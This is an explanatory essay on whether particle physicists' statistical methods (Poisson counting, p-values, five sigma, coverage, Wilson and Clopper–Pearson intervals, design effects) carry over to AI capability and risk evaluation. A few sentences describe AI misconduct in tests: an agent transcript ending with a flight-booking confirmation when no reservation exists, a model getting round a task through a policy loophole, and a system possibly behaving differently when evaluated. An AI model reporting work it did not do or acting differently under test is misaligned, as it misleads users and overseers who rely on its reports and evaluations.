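# Do particle physicists' statistical procedures carry over to measuring AI capability and risk?

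## What do physicists and AI evaluators each try to learn from their data?

Particle physicists study the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them. Their experiments typically collide particles at high energy, record what comes out, and search the data for something rare, such as a new particle or a decay that current theory does not predict. Ordinary processes can mimic most of these, and chance can make a few ordinary events look like a pattern. Particle physicists have therefore developed shared statistical procedures for deciding when they have found something, and for stating what they have ruled out when they have not.

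AI evaluation is younger and less uniform than particle physics. An evaluator gives an AI system tasks, grades the results, and uses the score to judge what the system can do (its capability) or how likely it is to do something harmful (part of its risk). Evaluators' questions resemble those of physicists. They ask whether a good score reflects real ability or luck, and how often a dangerous behaviour might still occur if it never appeared in testing. Whether the physicists' methods carry over depends on how alike the two kinds of data are.

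### A counting experiment

Suppose physicists run an underground detector for a year to look for collisions with dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They decide in advance what such a collision should look like and count the number of events that match, n. Some matching events come from ordinary sources, such as radioactive contamination in the apparatus. Physicists call these events the *background*, and b is the number expected on average. If dark matter strikes the detector, it adds a *signal*, which averages s events. Nobody can tell from a single event which source produced it. The physicists know n, have an estimate of b, and want to learn about s. Lyons (2012), in *Discovery or fluke*, uses b = 3.1 and n = 16 as an example of a strong excess.

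If events arrive at random and independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n) = (s + b)ⁿ e^−(s+b) / n!

If s + b = 3, for instance, the experiment records exactly three events 22% of the time and none 5% of the time.

Physicists usually estimate b by simulation. As Brenner (2025) outlines in *Validation & Evaluation in Physics*, a computer program uses a theory's predictions and a model of the detector to generate random artificial events, which physicists then compare with the real data.

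### An AI evaluation

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an evaluation. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion of success, and each attempt at it is a *trial*. A *grader* scores the trial, and may be a program that runs tests on the submitted code, another AI model working from a rubric, or a human expert. The score can depend on what the grader checks, because the record of a trial may end with a message confirming a flight booking while the airline's database holds no reservation. A *suite* is a collection of tasks aimed at one skill or behaviour, and the usual score is the share of tasks or trials passed. That score measures the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

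Chance affects an AI system's score in two ways. First, a model's output varies between runs, so it can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In Anthropic's example, a system with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³), which matters to a customer who needs reliable service. By the same arithmetic, it passes at least one of the three 98% of the time, which matters to someone worried about an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Second, the score depends on which tasks are chosen. A system may pass one task 90% of the time and another 50%, so a different selection would have produced a different score.

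Some evaluation errors come from flawed tasks rather than chance. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Its Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

Evaluations also have what physicists call a background. On a test of 20 questions with four options each, a system that guesses at random gets five right on average, and knowledge shows up as correct answers beyond those five. The background is harder to identify on open-ended tasks, though a grader that passes bad work would add to it.

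### Testing whether anything is there

A physicist starts from the *null hypothesis*, the claim that nothing new is present (s = 0). For the multiple-choice test, the null hypothesis is that the system is guessing. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. *Statistics for Particle Physicists* (Cowan, 2026), a course for summer students at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives an example with an expected background of 0.5 events and an observed count of 5. Adding the Poisson probabilities of five events, six events and so on gives p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one chance in 5,800. If the system gets ten of the 20 questions right, p = 0.014.

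Such numbers are hard to remember, so physicists convert them to a *significance* in *sigma*, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal (bell-shaped) curve at which the remaining tail has area p. Cowan's example comes to 3.6 sigma and the quiz to 2.2. Physicists conventionally require five sigma, p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, to claim a discovery, partly because weaker signals have vanished before. With a background of 0.5, reaching five sigma takes eight events.

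The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. With b = 0.5, the probability of exactly five events is 0.00016 if s = 0 and 0.175 if s = 4.5, the best-fitting value. Five events are therefore about 1,100 times as probable with that signal as with none. When both hypotheses are fully specified, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test with the same rate of false alarms is more likely to detect the signal than one based on this ratio. The likelihood is not a probability for s, and its values for different s need not add up to one.

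### Intervals and limits

A best-fitting value alone doesn't show how much uncertainty a small count leaves. A *confidence interval* shows this by including every value of the unknown that a test at the chosen level would not reject. *Statistics* (Cowan and Lista, 2025), a chapter of the Particle Data Group's reference review for the field, tabulates the boundaries for small counts. For five events, they are 1.97 and 10.51. A true mean of 1.97 would produce five or more events only 5% of the time, and a true mean of 10.51 would produce five or fewer only 5% of the time, so they bound a 90% interval for s + b. Subtracting a background of 0.5 leaves s between about 1.5 and 10.0.

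The 90% describes the procedure. *Coverage* is how often, over repeated experiments, an interval procedure captures the true value, and it can differ from the stated figure. Lyons (2026), in *Practical statistics*, has students calculate the coverage of the interval n ± √n, which is supposed to be 68%, at two nearly equal true means. It is 72% at 3.41 and 53% at 3.42. The drop comes from the experiments that count two events, about 19% of the total, because their interval runs from 0.586 to 3.414 and so includes 3.41 but not 3.42. Such jumps are unavoidable because counts are whole numbers, so a procedure whose coverage never falls below the stated figure must exceed it at some true means.

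An *upper limit* is the largest value of a rate or effect that the data do not exclude at a stated confidence level. With no observed events and no expected background, the 95% upper limit on the mean is 3.00, because a process with a mean of 3 produces no events 5% of the time. In another of Cowan's exercises, the expected background is b = 4.5 and the observed count is n = 5, so the upper limit on the mean signal s is 10.51 − 4.5, or about 6.0. A count barely above the expected background is thus compatible both with no signal and with a signal larger than the background.

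### Two meanings of probability

Everything so far belongs to the *frequentist* school, which defines probability as the long-run frequency of an outcome in repeatable trials. Under that definition, neither a hypothesis nor a constant of nature has a probability. *Bayesians* use probability for degrees of belief, which they tie to betting, so someone who thinks an event is 20% likely should accept odds of 4 to 1 on it. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, the belief about the unknown before seeing the data. It then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to total one, which gives the *posterior*, the belief after seeing the data.

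Another of Lyons's problems illustrates the difference. An experiment expects 100 events if a hypothetical particle does not exist and 110 if it does. It observes 130, so the p-value of the null hypothesis is 0.1%, and the laboratory's publicity officer announces 99.9% certainty that the particle is real. The officer has mistaken the probability of the data given the hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior probability. The likelihood of 130 events is about 11 times higher with the particle than without it, though 130 is rather high even if the particle exists. A physicist who gave the particle a 1% chance beforehand should therefore raise that to about 10%, and one who began at 50% should raise it to 92%.

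The Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval is the *credible interval*, a range that holds the unknown value with a stated probability, given a prior and the data. With no events, no background and a prior that spreads belief evenly over all s ≥ 0, 95% of the posterior lies below 3.00, which is also the frequentist limit. But for b = 4.5 and n = 5, the same prior gives an upper limit of 6.6, while the frequentist limit is 6.0. Another conventional prior, the Jeffreys prior for this problem, is proportional to 1/√s and lowers the limit for zero events from 3.00 to 1.9.

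Frequentists and Bayesians mean different things by an interval, even when they report the same numbers. A frequentist who reports a 90% interval is claiming that the method used produces intervals containing the true value in at least 90% of experiments, and is making no probability statement about that particular interval. A Bayesian who reports the same interval is 90% sure that the true value lies inside it. The frequentist needs no prior but has to consider data that could have occurred and did not. The Bayesian uses only the data that did occur but has to justify the prior, which hardly matters when data are plentiful but can matter a great deal when there are only five events.

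### What physics students learn

The courses cover much of the same material. *Probability and Statistics for Particle Physicists* (Ocariz, 2014) is a write-up of three lectures, given mostly to PhD students, that move from basic probability to maximum likelihood and then to hypothesis tests and intervals. Cowan's four lectures of July 2026 follow a similar order and end with systematic uncertainties, which come from the instrument or the model and do not shrink with more data of the same kind. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), which grew out of two hours of teaching at CERN in 2009, covers foundations instead, on the grounds that most physicists who lecture on statistics stick to practical data analysis. Cowan and Lista's chapter serves as a reference, and the Particle Data Group (2026) lists it among the major revisions in its latest edition.

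A student who has taken one of these courses would handle a search roughly as follows. To decide whether to claim a discovery, the student would compute the p-value of the null hypothesis. To measure a quantity, they would use the likelihood ratio and keep every value whose log-likelihood is within half a unit of the maximum, which gives a 68% interval when there is enough data. For five events, this method gives a mean between 3.1 and 7.6, though five events are too few to rely on the 68% figure. If the search found nothing, they would publish an upper limit at 90% or 95% confidence. These levels are far looser than five sigma, and Lyons borrows Cowan's explanation for the difference: if you have lost your keys at home, being 90% sure that they are not in the kitchen is reason enough to try another room.

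The more places physicists search, the more likely they are to find an excess somewhere by chance. They call this the *look-elsewhere effect* and need to correct for it. If an excess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising at any given place, the chance of finding one somewhere among 100 independent places is nearly 10%.

Students learn Bayesian methods as an alternative to frequentist ones. Lyons reports that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, are encouraged to use both when they measure a quantity. Bayesian tests of one hypothesis against another are still very unusual, because the two hypotheses generally need different priors and the result depends on how those priors are scaled.

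### Four assumptions

These procedures lean on features of physics experiments that physicists can often take for granted. Four of them matter for AI evaluation.

1. *Events are independent.* Ocariz calls this a key feature of collider physics: one collision has no influence on the next. The Poisson formula relies on it, and so does the practice of multiplying the probabilities of separate events into one likelihood. In an evaluation, it would mean that once the overall success rate is known, the result on one task carries no information about the result on another.

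2. *Experimenters can simulate the background.* Physicists can generate artificial experiments that contain no signal and see how often chance alone produces an excess. Checking a five-sigma claim by brute force may take several times 10⁷ of them, by Cowan and Lista's estimate. The evaluator's equivalent is knowing what scores a system would get if it lacked the ability in question.

3. *The object measured does not react to the test.* A radioactive nucleus in the detector wall decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is looking for dark matter. For an AI system, the matching assumption is that it behaves under evaluation as it would in use.

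4. *Experimenters can collect fresh data.* In 1984 the Crystal Ball experiment, at the German laboratory DESY, found a 4.2-sigma peak that looked like a new particle. As Brenner recounts, the team took more data in 1985 and the peak went away. Fresh data cost time, since precision improves only with the square root of the running time and halving an uncertainty means running four times as long. An evaluator would need a supply of new tasks of the same kind, which the system has not met in training and its developers have not tuned it to pass.

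## How do AI evaluation reports state uncertainty, and are their error bars right?

Physics students learn to report an interval with every measurement and to check how often such intervals contain the true value. AI evaluators have no common training of this kind. Many published scores have no interval, and many of the published intervals are narrower than readers assume or than the data justify.

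### What evaluators print beside a score

Developers compare AI systems on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used statistical tests. AI companies have begun to print error bars more often, but Arawjo found most of them hard to interpret. Google DeepMind gave the accuracy of a mathematics system plus or minus one standard error. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, labelled its plus-or-minus figure only a "range". Anthropic described its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" and gave no confidence level. The only clearly labelled 95% confidence intervals Arawjo found were from METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete.

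The *standard error* is the standard deviation that a score would have if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times. For a system that passes a share p̂ of n independent tasks, the usual estimate is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Suppose a system passes 27 of 30 tasks. Its score is 90% with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so an error bar of one standard error on each side runs from about 85% to 95%. Under ideal conditions, such bars capture the true rate 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues that people read them as close to certain. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it is about twice as long.

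Physicists also use 68% intervals, because the likelihood rule students learn for measurements produces them. The convention does little harm when all readers know it. Readers of an AI leaderboard share no such convention, so they can't tell which interval an unlabelled bar shows.

Most readers use error bars to compare systems, but whether two bars overlap is a poor guide to whether one system is better. If two 95% bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the hypothesis that the systems are equally good is about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The systems have also normally taken the same test, and models tend to fail the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarises a paper by Evan Miller, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions in popular benchmarks. Much of the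 luck in the choice of questions therefore cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

For example, suppose two models score 80% and 76% on the same 500 questions. Their 95% intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% and 72.3% to 79.7%, overlap. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 2.6 points, and the 4-point gap would be only 1.5 standard errors. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the evaluator subtracts 2 × 0.5 × SE₁ × SE₂ under the square root, which reduces the standard error to 1.9 points and makes the gap 2.2 standard errors.

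Anthropic also recommends calculating beforehand how many questions a comparison needs. If scores are near 80% and the correlation is the same, an evaluator needs about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% significance level. Many evaluations have far fewer.

Official guidance has started to recommend reporting uncertainty. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST invited comments on it until the end of March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and making claims no broader than the benchmark supports. An evaluator could follow that advice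 with either kind of error bar, although a 95% confidence interval is about twice as long as a bar showing one standard error either side.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also separates chance variation in outputs from chance variation in the choice of tasks, and warns that prompt format and task conditions may shift results in ways the analysis does not capture.

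Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, have built on the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to balance the number of items, which determines what a test can detect, against cost. Interpreting the results is outside its scope. Official guidance thus encourages evaluators to report an interval but gives them little help in choosing one, and the choice matters most when there are few tasks.

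### Why the usual interval fails with few tasks

The textbook 95% interval, or Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. For 27 successes in 30 tasks, the interval runs from 79% to 101%, so its upper limit is higher than any possible success rate.

Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values but not fix their cause. The normal curve is symmetrical, but a system with a high success rate has much more room to score below that rate than above it. The formula also estimates the spread from the observed score, so a lucky score makes the uncertainty look smaller.

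The effect on coverage is easy to calculate. Take a system whose true success rate is 90% and give it 30 tasks:

- It passes all 30 about 4% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%.
- It passes 29 about 14% of the time. The interval then runs from 90.2% to 103% and just misses the true rate.
- It passes 22 or fewer slightly less than 1% of the time, and the interval lies entirely below 90%.

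The interval therefore misses the true value 19% of the time instead of 5%. Lyons sets physics students the same exercise with n ± √n, and the result is similar.

The *Wilson interval* avoids most of the problem by calculating the spread from each candidate rate instead of from the observed score. For every possible true rate p, the evaluator works out the standard error that p would produce, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If p were 74.4%, the standard error would be 8.0 points, and a score of 90% would be right at the upper edge of what the test allows. If p were 96.5%, the standard error would be only 3.3 points, and 90% would be at the lower edge. The interval is therefore 74% to 97%. Solving for the two ends gives a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell, with z = 1.96:

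[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the system with a true rate of 90%, the Wilson interval contains that rate 97% of the time. For a score of 27 out of 30, it also lowers the bottom of the range from 79% to 74%, which matters to anyone who needs to know how unreliable the system might be.

Like physicists' confidence intervals, the Wilson interval contains every value that a test would not reject, but its test uses a normal approximation. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities instead. It is the closest equivalent for pass rates to the boundaries that Cowan and Lista tabulate for event counts. For 27 tasks passed out of 30, it runs from 73% to 98%.

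Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in a 2025 position paper that evaluators should not use the textbook formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula needs more tasks when the true success rate is close to 0% or 100%. With 15 tasks and a true rate of 98%, a system gets a perfect score 74% of the time. The interval is then the single point 100%, which misses the true rate, so the formula's intervals contain the true rate only about 26% of the time.

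### Checking intervals by simulation

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested eleven kinds of interval for pass-or-fail tasks in this way. The paper introduces evalstats, a free software package that picks a method according to the type and amount of data. To choose the package's defaults, Arawjo set twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, generated 2,000 artificial evaluations for each combination of rate and number of tasks, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

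Arawjo then repeated the simulation with real results, drawing small random sets of tasks from large benchmarks that models had already taken and treating the score on the full benchmark as the true rate. The table gives the coverage of intervals that should contain the true rate 95% of the time.

| Interval and data in Arawjo's tests | 15 tasks | 30 tasks | 50 tasks | 80 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
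| Textbook, artificial data | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Textbook, real results | 85% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Wilson, artificial data | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Wilson, real results | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The textbook interval does much better on the real results, probably because seven of the twelve rates in the artificial data were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the formula is weakest. The 69% figure is therefore too pessimistic for a benchmark on which models score between 40% and 70%. It may be about right for safety tests, in which evaluators often hope to see a harmful behaviour rarely or never. In the worst combination of rate and size, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 17% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it at least 91% of the time in every combination.

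The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, did no better than the textbook formula. It builds thousands of imitation datasets by drawing repeatedly from the observed results and measures how much the score varies among them. If a system passed all 15 tasks, it also passes every task in each imitation dataset, so the interval again has no width. In the bootstrap's basic form, its intervals contained the true score 69% of the time with 15 tasks and 91% with 100. Arawjo strongly advises against using it with fewer than 100 tasks, and evalstats prints no statistics for fewer than 15.

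The Clopper–Pearson interval had at least 95% coverage everywhere, but was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval on average. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for ordinary evaluations, which is sensible when an evaluator makes many comparisons and can tolerate 91% coverage in unfavourable cases. An evaluator certifying that a single potentially dangerous system is safe has more reason to accept a wider interval in exchange for guaranteed coverage.

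Physicists' procedure for simulating coverage carries over to AI evaluation almost unchanged. It requires a rule for making intervals and a set of assumed true values, but no knowledge of the system's inner workings. The evaluator has to choose assumed rates that resemble the real ones, as the two textbook rows of the table show. The tasks in Arawjo's artificial data were also independent of one another. If they had come in groups of near-copies, the Wilson interval would no longer have 95% coverage.

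### Tasks that resemble one another

Evaluators often write several tasks from one source. A reading test may include five questions about the same passage, and a coding benchmark may include fifty tasks from the same software project. A system that can handle the passage or project will tend to do well on all of its tasks, so each additional task adds less new information. Tasks form a *task family* when they are so alike that success on one predicts success on the others.

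The strength of the resemblance is the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if the tasks are independent and 1 if all the tasks in a family pass or fail together. To find the uncertainty of an average, a statistician adds up the variance of every score and the covariance of every pair. If each family has m tasks, each score contributes its own variance plus a share ρ of that variance for each of its m − 1 relatives. The variance of the average is therefore larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor called the *design effect*:

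1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 300 tasks in 30 families of 10, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision, is 300/3.7, or about 81. If the system passes 270 of the 300 tasks, the Wilson interval is 86% to 93% when the tasks are treated as independent. Using 81 in place of 300 in the formula widens it to 82% to 95%.

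Writing more tasks for the same families barely helps. Doubling each family to 20 tasks raises the total to 600 but the effective sample size only to 90. The effective sample size cannot exceed 30/0.3 = 100, however many tasks each family has. Doubling the number of families instead, with 10 tasks in each, would raise it to 162.

An evaluator does not need to know ρ in advance if there are enough families. In Miller's paper, Anthropic recommends *clustered standard errors*, which are common in the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each task's score, adds up the differences within each family and squares each family's total. The evaluator then adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. When tasks within a family are unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel before the squaring. When tasks pass or fail together,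 their differences tend to have the same sign, which makes the family totals and the standard error larger. In families of ten whose tasks always agree, the clustered standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the ordinary standard error.

Anthropic found that clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as ordinary ones on some popular benchmarks. Tripling the standard error means a design effect of nine, so 900 questions would give as much precision as 100 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored this could easily report a difference between two models that was due to chance.

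Qiu measured the effect of drawing a fixed number of problems from fewer sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A small mathematics model answered the variants, and Qiu drew sets of 100 problems 1,000 times from different numbers of templates. The table's last two columns give the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval and of a bootstrap that resamples whole templates rather than single problems.

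| How Qiu drew 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the real spread of scores more than tripled. Results on variants of the same template were strongly correlated, with ρ around 0.74, so by the design-effect formula 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. The measured spread grew even more than the formula predicts because the sets with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, and drawing without replacement from a small pool makes scores vary less.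 Qiu had to correct for this to get the prediction right.

The template bootstrap works well with many templates but poorly with ten. Clustered standard errors have the same weakness, because ten families are too few to estimate reliably how much families differ. With only one family, that variation can't be estimated at all. Qiu shows this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When all 40 tasks in a set came from one repository, a bootstrap that resampled repositories had zero coverage.

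Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or the published results of earlier systems, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated sets, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for mathematics and to 94% or 95% for programming. Results from three earlier systems were nearly enough to plan a typical new evaluation on SWE-bench Verified. The correction worked less well when success meant at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, the kind of measure that matters when an attacker can keep trying. On that measure, coverage reached only 76% with ten templates.

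The value of ρ varies a great deal between benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, it was only about 0.04 for a typical system, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. It also varied between systems on the same tasks. An evaluator therefore cannot take ρ = 0.3 from a worked example, or 0.74 from a mathematics test, and apply it to a new set of cyberattack tasks.

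The choice of families is also a judgement. When Qiu grouped the problems of another mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty, the formula again appeared to fit, with ρ = 0.40, because different draws contained different mixtures of subjects and difficulties. Once every draw had the same mixture, the ordinary interval covered the true value 99% of the time. Qiu advises fixing the mixture first and only then checking whether tasks from the same source resemble each other.

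Physics offers little help with any of this, because collisions are independent and a physicist who has recorded 300 events can usually count them as 300 separate observations. Evaluators can learn more from survey research, the source of the design effect, where people in the same district or household tend to give similar answers. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that even repeated evaluations often vary more than independent pass-or-fail trials should, especially when the AI system acts as an agent.

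### This benchmark or all tasks like it

A score of 90% can describe how well a system does on the tasks in a benchmark or how well it would do on the wider set of tasks the benchmark represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*, and shows that they need different error bars even when the score is the same.

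Suppose a benchmark has 100 unrelated tasks, and a system passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%. On every task, the variance of a single attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance between tasks is 0.4² = 0.16, because each task's success rate is 0.4 from that average. The two variances add up to 0.25.

With one attempt at each task, the standard error for benchmark accuracy, which covers only these 100 tasks, is √(0.09/100), or 3 points. Generalized accuracy treats the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger set, so the choice of tasks adds variance and the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. Ten attempts at each task reduce the variance from repeated attempts to 0.009. The standard error then falls to 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 4.1 for generalized accuracy, because more attempts don't reduce the error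 from sampling only 100 tasks.

The ordinary standard error, which treats each task's score as one random draw, is right for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set of questions) but too large for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set. Anthropic's research paper concerns generalized accuracy, because it treats questions as a sample from an unseen "question universe". But Anthropic has labelled some of its own error bars as made by resampling within problems, and these seem to reflect only the variation between attempts. A reader who took them for the uncertainty about a model's general ability would be overconfident.

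Separating the two sources of variation also shows whether a system's failures are consistent, which the score alone does not. One system may fail the same 30 tasks out of 100 on every run, while another fails a different 30 each time. The comment from Princeton University recommends running each task several times, because a developer can work on a fixed set of failures but a user cannot prepare for unpredictable ones.

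Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with *generalized linear mixed models*. In a simple version, the chance that system j passes task i depends on the system's ability, aⱼ, and the task's easiness, bᵢ:

log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ + bᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so ability and easiness can be added without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. The model is "mixed" because it treats the systems as fixed and the tasks as random draws from a wider population, usually one whose easiness follows a normal curve. Fitting it to many systems together gives estimates of each system's ability, each task's easiness and how much easiness varies between tasks. The model is closely related to the Bayesian models that some evaluators use for small datasets.

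Keller and colleagues applied this method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gave scores similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the method's assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. The researchers also found that chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology ones, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

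In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with their results on the arguments, their results on the table problems were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same problem but varied more from one problem to the next. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of general ability on table problems should therefore write more of them, while repeated attempts would help more with the arguments.

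Neither mixed models nor clustered errors can show that benchmark tasks represent the wider set of tasks. In a collider, each recorded collision is a random draw from the process the physicist wants to study, apart from detector losses that simulation can estimate. Benchmark tasks are written by people, not drawn at random from all the work an AI system might do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automated grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore covers tasks that the same people might have written by the same method. Extending it to the work of a real programmer or attacker requires separate evidence that the tasks resemble that work.

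## Does the five-sigma rule for discovery fit claims about what an AI can do?

An error bar shows how uncertain a score is, but an evaluator must still decide when to announce that an AI system can do something, or that one system is better than another. Particle physicists announce a discovery at five sigma. They adopted that threshold after many apparent particles turned out not to be real, rather than deriving it from theory. Their reasons fit some claims about AI much better than others.

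### Why physicists ask for five sigma

In the 1960s physicists looked for new particles in photographs of bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. From the tracks they calculated what mass a parent particle would need to break up into the particles they saw. They plotted these masses in histograms, where a new particle would appear as a bump, but a chance cluster of events can look the same.

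Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many bumps chance should produce. Physicists around the world were measuring about 2 million collisions a year. The outgoing particles from each collision could be combined in an average of 17 ways, so physicists were calculating about 35 million masses a year, enough to fill 15,000 histograms of typical size. Each histogram had about 40 columns, and a bump could start at any column and span one or more. Rosenfeld guessed that a histogram contained between 10 and 100 places where a fluctuation could deceive a sensible physicist. Even with the lower figure, the field was producing "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year".

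Chance produces an excess of at least four sigma at about one place in 32,000, so physicists looking at 100,000 potential bumps a year should have expected about three such flukes a year, and about 135 of at least three sigma. Rosenfeld set out to review the evidence for "far-out" mesons, which could not consist of a quark and an antiquark as ordinary mesons do, and found about as many published claims as flukes would explain. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) calculate in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that at five sigma, the same number of potential bumps would produce only one fluke in 35 years.

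Enthusiasm made the problem worse, because a physicist who saw a bump of two or three sigma could raise it to four or five by redrawing the smooth background curve or by selecting events that made the bump stand out. Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch wrote a program called Game that hid a physicist's real histogram among 100 random ones, generated from a smooth curve with no particle in it. Colleagues who tried to pick out the most surprising histogram often chose a fake. Grosso and colleagues recount that the first time anyone used the program, the experimenter picked two fakes and dismissed the real histogram.

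Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma, but said experimenters could publish a smaller bump, only as a reason to repeat the experiment. Doubling the data multiplies the significance of a real effect by about √2, so a real three-sigma bump should grow to about 4.2 sigma, while a fluke tends to fade. In 2015 both large general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider saw an excess of photon pairs at the same energy, but the excess disappeared in the larger samples of 2016.

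Physicists can now correct for the number of places a single search examines, but nobody can count the places a whole field examines, so the five-sigma threshold still has to allow for those. It also allows for some measurement errors. Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, points out that if systematic uncertainty dominates and physicists estimate it at half its true size, a three-sigma fluctuation will look like six sigma. By the same arithmetic, a result announced at three sigma would really be at 1.5, with a p-value of 7%. A result announced at five sigma would really be at 2.5, with a p-value of 0.6%, and would still be some evidence despite the error.

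The five-sigma rule does not protect against a large mistake that nobody has thought of. In 2011 physicists reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The effect was six sigma, with a p-value of about one in a billion. Few physicists believed it, although Kyle Cranmer of New York University told the physics magazine Symmetry that no one was arguing about the statistics. They began looking for a fault within minutes of the announcement, and the cause turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable. A fault of that kind shifts the measurements in the same direction every time, so timing more neutrinos would only have raised the significance.

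Physicists also require stronger evidence for more surprising claims. Their established theory predicts that Higgs bosons are sometimes produced in pairs, so many would accept three sigma as evidence of this, and Lyons would call the result a confirmation instead of a discovery. But when a 2022 measurement of the W boson's mass disagreed with the theory by seven sigma, physicists waited for other experiments. Evidence just below five sigma is also nearly as strong as evidence just above it. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) recounts that when two teams announced the Higgs boson in 2012, one had five sigma from its most powerful channels and 4.9 after adding others as planned. The second team had independently reached five sigma with a different detector and measured similar production rates, which supported the discovery more than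 another tenth of a sigma would have.

### When one success is enough

A claim that a capability exists, such as "this model can break into a secured network", may need only one success, provided that luck could not have produced it and the evaluator can reproduce it. Claims about rates, such as "this model passes more often than a guesser would" or "model A passes more often than model B", always need statistics.

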